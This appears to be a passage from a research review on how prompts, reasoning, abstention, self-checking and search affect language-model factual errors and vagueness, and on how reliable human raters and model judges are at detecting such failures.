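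Cohen and colleagues worked on the opposite fault, answers that are true but more general than they need to be. They first trained the model to give a more specific answer where its own was correct but general, and to abstain where its own was wrong. They then trained it with the scoring rule described earlier, which rewards specific answers and penalizes errors. On questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2.

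A model that is unsure of a year always faces a trade-off between detail and accuracy, because "1755" is more specific than "the 1750s" but more likely to be wrong. The model may also be giving general answers when it could be precise, and precise answers when it knows only enough for a general one. Correcting both errors makes its answers more specific and more often true.

### When a vaguer answer is an improvement

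Removing detail improves an answer when the detail was probably wrong and the remaining claim still helps the reader. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues point out that dropping the word "first" would have left a true and informative statement.

How much detail an answer can leave out depends on the decision it has to support. Suppose the couple's train leaves at 14:00 on Sunday, and the model is unsure exactly when the tile museum opens that day. "It opens in the afternoon" is enough to make Saturday the safer choice. "It opens on Sundays" is also true, but the couple might plan a Sunday visit they can't make.

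The couple also can't tell from "It opens on Sundays" that the model was uncertain about the hours. They would know what to look up if the answer were "I don't know the Sunday hours, so check before you go." Goren and colleagues recommend making it clear when an answer has lost detail in this way, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

A hedged answer is sometimes even better than a general one because it keeps the model's best guess, as in "It probably opens at 14:00, but check." That guess is useful to someone who will check it but risky for someone who won't. Goren and colleagues did not compare their revised answers with hedged ones, so it is unclear which kind readers would prefer.

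If the threshold is too high, the answer loses almost all its detail. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, someone asks why a friend has not replied for three days after a small argument. The original answer from gpt-oss-120b suggests that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. With a threshold of 90%, this becomes "your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state", which would pass a test that counted only false claims.

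## How prompts, reasoning and search change the rates

Users can reword a question, let the model reason for longer or switch on web search. To test whether one of these changes helps, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without it.

Comparing prompts used for different tasks doesn't show whether the prompts changed the error rate. If short questions about Lisbon get more false answers than long ones, the short questions may be worse prompts, or they may be about more obscure places. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wrong with Confidence* that an analysis of 369,837 real queries had this problem. It linked missing information in queries to more hallucination, but those queries may also have been harder. Si and colleagues told their program to consider feasibility and still got some proposals that needed too many resources, but they reported no run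 without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

Even on the same task, a model's error rate can fall because it answered more questions correctly or because it answered fewer questions. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) makes this distinction and recommends changing only the wording and counting correct answers, hedged answers and confident errors.

### Leaving out part of the question

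Sadi and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 142 factual questions. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out whom or what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models answered both versions in May 2026, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The study collected 5,620 responses, of which 1,420 were answers to these questions and the rest concerned opinions and the effects of a user's identity. Two raters divided the scoring, with both scoring the same 600 responses.

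| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When questions were incomplete, the error rate among attempted answers rose by about 13 percentage points. Wrong answers still fell slightly as a share of all prompts, because the models asked for clarification on a third of the incomplete questions. In the 469 cases where a model attempted both the complete and incomplete versions of a question, 97 answers went from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct, a net rise in errors of 16 percentage points.

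The error rate may include true statements that misread what the user meant. For example, a model might take "this chief" to be Sitting Bull and correctly name his tribe, but its answer won't match the key if the user meant a different chief.

Users would have had little warning of this. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely", so the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt is probably below 75.3%.

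The effect varied widely between models. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

A question can also mislead a model by assuming something false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked about them in several ways. On a sample of the terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain about 6% of the time when asked whether a term existed and about 42% of the time when asked what it meant.

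### General-purpose improvements to a prompt

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested whether general advice in a prompt helps with every task. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, extracted data into a strict format and answered questions from supplied text with citations. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.)

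| Prompt | Llama, extraction | Qwen, extraction | Llama, citations | Qwen, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 4 | 19 | 26 |
| General rules after the user's message | 2 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Full set of improvements in the system prompt | 28 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| General guidance that keeps each task's own rules | 29 | 25 | 16 | 21 |

The general rules improved Qwen's extraction but made its answers with citations much worse. Llama's changes on the citation task were small enough to be due to chance. A fifth prompt, which added only a short reminder to follow instructions, changed almost nothing. On a third task, which tested instructions about format and refusals, no prompt changed the result by more than four cases.

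None of these checks directly measures vagueness, infeasibility or factual error. Most extraction failures with the basic prompt were formatting errors, such as adding an explanation around the data. The citation check looked for citation marks and expected words but did not test whether the claims were true. Commey wrote the prompts and the tests, and ran each case only once.

### Asking for more detail

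Asking for concrete detail should make an answer less vague, but it may also push a model past the facts it can state reliably. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested a similar case by comparing long answers confined to one topic with long answers that could cover two. For early life and career, 86.0% of facts were supported when each answer kept to one topic and 88.3% when it could cover both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The paper concludes that models run out of facts they can state reliably and fill the remaining space with doubtful ones.

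That experiment did not directly ask for concrete detail. Chen and colleagues came closer to doing so with a prompt that led models through a peer review step by step. The reviews referred more often to the content of the paper being reviewed, but the evidence for their claims was weaker.

A longer answer isn't necessarily more specific. In another part of their study, Sadi and colleagues asked medical questions with and without saying who was asking. The answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user and between 259 and 268 for a user described as a patient, physician or researcher. They did not measure whether the extra words were useful.

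### Permission to abstain

Allowing a model to say "I don't know" can greatly reduce its wrong answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to answer only when sure. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered more than 90% of the questions wrongly without the instruction and about 30% with it. It had few correct answers to lose, and answered only 3.3% correctly with the instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions when given the instruction, so Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction for those two models.

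*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how many correct answers models can lose under such an instruction. Moon gave twelve versions of small open models 500 short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%.

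Moon's scores imply that the models answered about 47% of the questions correctly when the prompt told them never to abstain. With the extra line, they answered about 8% correctly and 1% wrongly. They avoided nearly all their errors but lost more than four-fifths of their correct answers.

Changing the threshold had little effect. With the extra line, raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make a model more cautious. Other changes of wording had much larger effects. Asking for brevity at the 75% threshold lowered abstention to 9%, while allowing the model to abstain without giving a threshold led to a rate of 55%.

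These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, who found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon tried the same wording on a corrected selection of the same questions, and none of the four fully trained small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The difference therefore probably comes from the models rather than the task.

Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, whose ten models almost never abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma 27B, given a prompt written for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

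Giving a model the option to abstain can also stop it from answering questions it could solve. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when true-or-false questions included "Unknown" as a third option. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had a similar effect, so at least some of the abstentions did not reflect real doubt.

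The scoring can hide this drawback. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions with no supporting evidence. The test counted every abstention as correct and every answer, even a true one, as a hallucination. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so the test measures only how often models abstain.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The learned behavior can be fragile. Moon trained a small model to abstain according to the threshold, and it answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. After Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at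 least 93%.

### Switching reasoning on

Reasoning can greatly improve plans. In BANGLAPLAN, it roughly quadrupled Qwen3.5-27B's share of correct plans on solvable problems.

Reasoning has a less consistent effect on factual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA with reasoning off (or minimal, for the GPT-5 models) and with it on. The last column is calculated from the other two.

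| Model | Correct, off and on | Wrong, off and on | Wrong among attempted, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1%, 41.4% | 24.5%, 14.9% | 55%, 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0%, 22.1% | 82.4%, 40.6% | 85%, 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6%, 22.4% | 29.1%, 48.1% | 70%, 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0%, 25.9% | 37.5%, 46.3% | 62%, 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8%, 3.3% | 77.1%, 30.0% | 95%, 90% |

Only the two GPT-5 models became much more reliable on the questions they answered. Gemini mainly answered more questions, and Qwen mainly answered fewer. The comparison for Claude is harder to interpret because its prompt also changed.

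Gains were larger on questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's share of correct answers on these rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Its share of wrong answers also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it answered many more of the questions. With minimal reasoning, it had abstained on three-quarters of them.

It is less obvious why reasoning helps a model recall a single fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the corrected SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When some of those facts were false, the final answer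 was more likely to be false.

Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases where a model answered correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that, with extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what a supplied situation contained, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect in the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

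These comparisons may understate the effect of reasoning, because turning reasoning off doesn't always stop it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that the off setting became less effective as questions moved from yes-or-no to open-ended.

### Reasoning for longer

Models that already reason gain much less from reasoning for longer. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at several reasoning lengths and found that most did not consistently become more accurate as they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning became more than eight times longer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had left unanswered at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in about 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it abstained rather than answering correctly.

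Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the reasoning it writes and R its final answer. Without outside sources, T can draw only on M, and R only on T. If I(A; X) is the information that X contains about A, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, further reasoning can't supply it. With m equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the correct one is at least

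1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For 365 possible birthdays and no information, the formula gives a lower limit of 88% on the error rate. This limit is loose, since a guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Reasoning can still help when the model contains the answer but has trouble retrieving it, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' results. Their main measure was also more favourable to reasoning, because it counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 answers was correct.

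Jung and Gonen found the opposite effect with gpt-oss-20b, which abstained more often when it reasoned longer. When they asked where invented terms came from or took place, the model failed to abstain 73% of the time at low reasoning effort and 44% at medium effort.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Jung and Gonen |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Real facts, many of them obscure | Invented terms and names |
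| Effort settings | Low to high | Low to medium |
| Instruction | Answer only when sure | None about abstaining |
| What counts as an error | A wrong answer | Any answer that is not an abstention |

More reasoning may help a model detect that a term doesn't exist, but it may also make the model more likely to guess at a real fact it has only partly learned. Jung and Gonen's result is less certain because they counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium reasoning effort the model often ran out of space before reaching one.

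Prompting gpt-oss-20b to reason more improved its recall of facts only slightly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions.

### Self-checking and search

Self-checking reduces factual errors mostly by making a model abstain. Kalai and colleagues reduced errors with a check that withheld an answer if two attempts disagreed. A version that had to choose the better attempt instead of abstaining raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

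Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 15 answers from the same model, which reduced GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers by 8 percentage points. On SimpleQA, about 74% of the errors that the vote removed became abstentions and 26% became correct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% became correct.

Moon tested a different check, in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct. A program used graded answers to turn this judgement into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the models gave correct answers to about 32% of questions and wrong answers to about 14%. With a threshold of 75%, the figures were 14% and 3%. This kept more correct answers than the "I abstain" line but let through more wrong ones.

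The program needs graded answers to similar questions. When Moon set it up on one collection of questions and used it on another, it could score worse at the 75% threshold than a model that refused every question. Selective abstraction has a similar problem when the model is overconfident.

Search can add information the model lacks. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning did not change its accuracy, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

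HalluHard's results show that models can still misreport their sources when they use search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented terms, probably because it returned no matches, but they did not measure how often. They expect search to help less with rare terms that have only a few matches.

For plans, neither extra information nor extra tools reliably help, as the earlier results from WorldTravel (supplied values) and SCHEDBench (solver code) show.

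### Effects on each failure

Few of these experiments measured vagueness or feasibility, so most cells in those two columns are empty.

| Intervention | Vague answers | Infeasible plans | Factual errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying missing information | | | Fall from 52.0% to 39.1% of attempted answers | Good, but only for five open models with little or no reasoning |
| General prompt rules | | | | Weak, since the tests covered format and citations on two small models |
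| Asking for detail | More specific peer reviews | | Two to three points more unsupported facts | Weak and mostly indirect |
| Permitting abstention | | | Far fewer, often with a large loss of correct answers | Strong for the direction, but the size depends on model and wording |
| Switching reasoning on | | More correct plans from one model | Much lower among attempted answers for two of five models | Moderate, mostly from 2025 models |
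| Reasoning for longer | | | No consistent fall, and often a rise | Moderate, from 14 older models |
| Self-checking | More general claims with selective abstraction | | Fewer, mainly through abstention | Fairly strong |
| Web search | | | Usually fewer | Moderate, from a few models |

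## How far human raters and model judges can be trusted

Unless a program can check the answers, an error rate depends on a person or a model deciding which ones are wrong. Comparing two raters' judgments shows where they disagree, but it doesn't reveal the answers they both misjudged.

### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose two raters read the same 100 travel plans and mark each one feasible or infeasible.

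| | Second rater: feasible | Second rater: infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: feasible | 92 | 3 |
| First rater: infeasible | 3 | 2 |

The two raters agreed on 94 plans, but 92 of those were plans that both passed. Each rater rejected five plans, and only two of those were the same.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and p_e the agreement we would expect if each rater rejected the same number of plans but chose them at random. Then

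κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each rater passed 95% of the plans. By chance, both would pass a plan 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both would reject it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.905. The raters actually agreed on 94 of the 100 plans, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. If they had still disagreed on six plans but each had rejected half of the 100, kappa would be 0.88. For the same reason, SCORE's annotators agreed more often about hazards than about locations but had a slightly lower kappa for hazards.

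When failures are rare, kappa depends on very few cases. If the two raters, who each rejected five plans, had agreed on three of those rejections instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Two raters who both believe that the Lisbon earthquake struck in 1775 will agree perfectly about that date, although it struck in 1755.

### Can judges find the poor texts?

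*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) could pick out poor summaries of news articles. The summaries came from SummEval, a 2021 collection written by much older systems. Three developers of summarisation systems and four crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Li, Wu and colleagues treated the developers' ratings as correct and counted anything from 1 to 3 as poor.

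The table compares GPT-4 with the crowd workers. "Found" is the share of poor summaries that each flagged (recall), and "right" is the share of each one's flags that were correct (precision).

| Quality | Poor summaries | GPT-4 found | GPT-4 right | Crowd found | Crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% | 22% | 46% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 71% | 65% | 17% | 8% |
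| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% | 30% | 9% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% | 17% | 24% |

GPT-4 missed about half of the incoherent summaries, and more than half of its flags for relevance were wrong. It did best on consistency, the quality closest to factual accuracy. The crowd workers did little better than chance. Only 8% of the summaries they flagged as inconsistent were inconsistent, compared with 9.6% expected in a random selection.

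Raw agreement would have hidden much of this. At these rates, the crowd workers would agree with the developers about the consistency of roughly 720 summaries in 1,000, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. GPT-4 would agree with the developers on about 935, with a kappa of 0.64. A judge that passed every summary would agree with them on 904 but find none of the 96 poor ones.

Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of several judges and measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On each quality, a panel of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher than its best member at detecting poor summaries. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member on coherence and about the same on the other qualities. In earlier work on short factual answers, by contrast, a panel of cheaper models matched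 human judgements better than one strong model did. Panels of more than three judges did little better.

The strong panel probably helped because its members had different weaknesses. GPT-4 scored very short summaries too low and Llama did the same with long ones, while Claude sometimes marked down a faithful summary for lacking a central theme. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. The gain may also be overstated, because Li and colleagues picked the three best judges using the same summaries they used to test the panel.

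Even the developers made rating errors, such as marking some summaries as fluent despite spelling mistakes that the models had detected. Today's model judges are much stronger than GPT-4, but the texts they grade probably have subtler faults, so current detection rates may be higher or lower than these.

### Closeness to a reference answer

Raters can also agree well while measuring something other than truth. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers rated the answers of ten AI products to 62 questions, producing 29,140 ratings. They compared each answer with a reference answer that experts had written and reviewed. A rating of 5 meant the answer captured all the key elements of the reference, and 1 meant it had nothing meaningful in common with it.

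"Response drift" is their term for a response's distance from the reference, not for change over time. It is calculated as (5 − rating) / 4. It averaged 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 49.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and between 77.6% and 80.5% for the other eight products, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2.

A deviation of 80% means an average rating of 1.8, not that 80% of the answers were false. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating for being organised differently from the reference or emphasising other points. ChatGPT's deviation on the ten mathematics questions was 79.6%, which would be implausible as an error rate for GPT-5.2.

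The agreement figures are high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. (Like kappa, both equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they also work for many raters and graded scores.) However, each volunteer put the questions to the products and rated the answers they received, so the volunteers were often rating different texts. The figures therefore measure agreement about how each product handled a question, not about the same answer. Removing the product names before the rating stage only partly blinded the volunteers, because they had seen which product gave each answer when they collected it.

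The study claims that automatic similarity measures shrink the differences between models by a factor of up to 28. The measures combined features such as shared words, similar meaning and length. Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 percentage points apart in the human ratings but only 1.2 points apart in automatic similarity, a ratio of about 28.

This figure depends on which models are compared. Claude and Mistral were 31.3 points apart in the human ratings and 5.5 in automatic similarity, a ratio of about 6. The ratio is not meaningful for Gemini and ChatGPT, because ChatGPT scored slightly higher on the automatic measure. The two scales also have different units, so their points are not equivalent.

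The similarity measures explained less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings across 620 combinations of product and question, which is a better reason to distrust them. But Aledhari and colleagues go too far when they conclude that only human-centred evaluation can detect response drift, because they did not test a model judge, which could have read the reference and applied the same five-point scale.

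### What specialists notice

Specialists know more than crowd workers, but they also overlook some kinds of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) listed 20 error types from 68 answers about scientific papers. Ten other scientists and engineers then wrote questions about papers of their own, which Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered. They commented on the answers, first freely and then using a checklist based on those error types.

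The table shows how many of the ten noticed each fault. The last column seems to leave out faults that a specialist had already mentioned.

| Fault | Unprompted | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Lacks details | 8 | 1 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
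| Gives false citation details | 1 | 8 |

Most of the specialists noticed missing detail without help, which suggests they are good judges of vagueness in their own field. They also recognised answers that were specific but evasive. For example, one asked how a kind of optical component is made and instead received a mostly true account of its properties and uses.

False citations were much harder to notice, even though the specialists were reading about papers they had written. Only one specialist spotted a false citation unprompted, and that was because the answer got their name wrong. With the checklist, eight noticed such errors according to the table, but the text lists only five. Everyone used the checklist last, so part of the increase may come from reading the answers a second time. The figures count specialists, not answers, so they don't show how often each fault occurred.

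Different checkers also notice different things. While building the list, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the notes of two specialists with those of a model developer. Of the 49 kinds of comment, both sides made 20, only the specialists made 15 and only the developer made 14. For one answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer noted that important information was missing, and the specialist also saw that the answer had left out the main early test, which produced most of the lessons.

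### Sorting errors automatically

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a model instead of specialists to produce ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error types. For each failed answer, the model received the question, a reference answer if there was one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It listed what a correct answer needed and gave the first major error a short label. It then grouped the labels into types.

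Missing elements and factual errors both rank higher in the paper's detailed statistics than in its main list. In the statistics, "missing required element" comes first, with 15.56% of the failures, and factual error comes eighth, with 5.72%.

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method more strictly. People described what was wrong with 297 failed answers from 12 sets of test questions. Several models then explained the same failures, and another model judged whether each explanation matched the human one.

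| Method | What the check asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ErrorAtlas | Does the failure fit one of the 17 types? | 95.2% |
| ErrorAtlas | Does the chosen type fit better than another type picked at random? | 92% |
| ErrorAtlas | Is the explanation of the failure correct? | 91.1% |
| Qualitative judge, GPT-4o | Does the explanation match the one a person wrote? | 66.3% |

Choosing between two types at random would score 50%, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks. For the 91.1%, a second model read the first model's explanation and decided whether to accept it. A plausible but wrong explanation would be more likely to pass that check than to match what a person had written independently. This may explain much of the gap between 91.1% and 66.3%, though the two studies also used different failures.

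The 66.3% also depends on a model's verdict, but Chirkova and colleagues compared several strong models with human verdicts on 50 cases and found that the models were right 85% to 90% of the time. Some mismatches were not real mistakes. In one, a person correctly wrote that the answer had stopped at the length limit, while GPT-4o wrote, also correctly, that it was incomplete.

GPT-4o correctly explained 32 of 34 failures at turning pizza orders into a structured format, but only 4 of 21 failures on lifestyle questions from internet forums. It also grouped the errors very differently from the human annotators, with an agreement of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Chirkova and colleagues attribute part of this difference to subjectivity, since two people might also group the same errors differently.

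Automatic sorting can also go wrong when it relies on a reference answer. In one example from ErrorAtlas, someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o correctly named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does. The method recorded an omission because the reference also listed more than a dozen inactive ingredients. Those matter to someone with an allergy, but many people asking probably want only the active ingredient.

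### When fluent wording hides a false answer

Readers who don't check an answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more references, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or impossible to open.

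The last round included questions about things that do not exist. One was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education from May 2025. LeChat, the chatbot from the French company Mistral, invented the changes. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then speculated about changes using other UNESCO documents, and none of the evaluators reported the speculation. Another question was about an invented summit in Brussels. Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on related subjects.

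Much of the material in these cases was real, which probably made the false part harder to notice. A reader who opened the references on the summit would have found reliable pages about AI and democracy, and would have had to search for the summit itself to discover the mistake. The evaluators also found the work tiring, and Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser.

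The study can't show how often fluent wording misleads people, because it had only three evaluators and doesn't report how often they accepted false answers. It also didn't compare the same false statement in polished and clumsy wording, so the effects of fluency, length and references can't be separated. Oliveira and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people trusted longer answers more even when those answers were less accurate.

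### Cost and consistency

The strongest argument for model judges is that they can read far more than people can. In the response drift study, 47 volunteers spent about 60 hours each, or about 2,800 hours in total. ErrorAtlas needed about 7,200 model calls, which took around three hours because most ran in parallel. The tasks were different, but the gap is large enough that many evaluations would not be done without model judges.

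A model judge also doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same instructions to every answer. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators confused criteria such as correctness and depth, and sometimes gave the same score for quite different reasons. A reference answer or marking guide makes a judge even more reliable, as in Kelly and colleagues' study.

But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. If it always marks short answers down, grading another thousand answers will make the average more precise but no more accurate. Some judgements are also harder than others, and Srinivas and colleagues' judge was less reliable on specificity than on truth.

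One compromise is to let a model screen the answers and have people check its work. At the rates GPT-4 achieved when judging consistency in SummEval, a judge would flag about 105 of 1,000 summaries, including 68 of the 96 poor ones. A person could read those 105 instead of all 1,000, but would never see the other 28 poor ones. Reading a random 200 of the summaries the judge passed would turn up about six more, enough to estimate how many the judge missed.

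### Which checker for which failure?

A program is the best way to check a plan with stated constraints, although people still need to confirm that it includes every constraint and interprets each one correctly. A model judge is useful for requirements that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a weekend trip sounds enjoyable.

Human raters and model judges both need to check factual claims against evidence. Without looking anything up, even an expert can miss a false citation to their own paper. A program can search a catalogue for the title and author, and a model with web access can then compare the claim with the source. People are most useful for checking claims with missing or conflicting evidence, and a sample of the claims the model has accepted.

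The best judge of whether an answer is too vague is someone who knows what the reader needs, ideally the reader. A specialist is a good substitute in a technical field. A model judge can compare many answers if its instructions specify the detail required, such as a date or a dose, but people should first test it on examples they have labelled themselves.

Open-ended research proposals need specialist reviewers, who can spot missing equipment or an unclear step. But even specialists can only predict how a project will turn out, and the scores of AI-generated ideas fell sharply after researchers carried out the projects. When a project is cheap enough to try, a small trial gives better evidence than another round of reviews.
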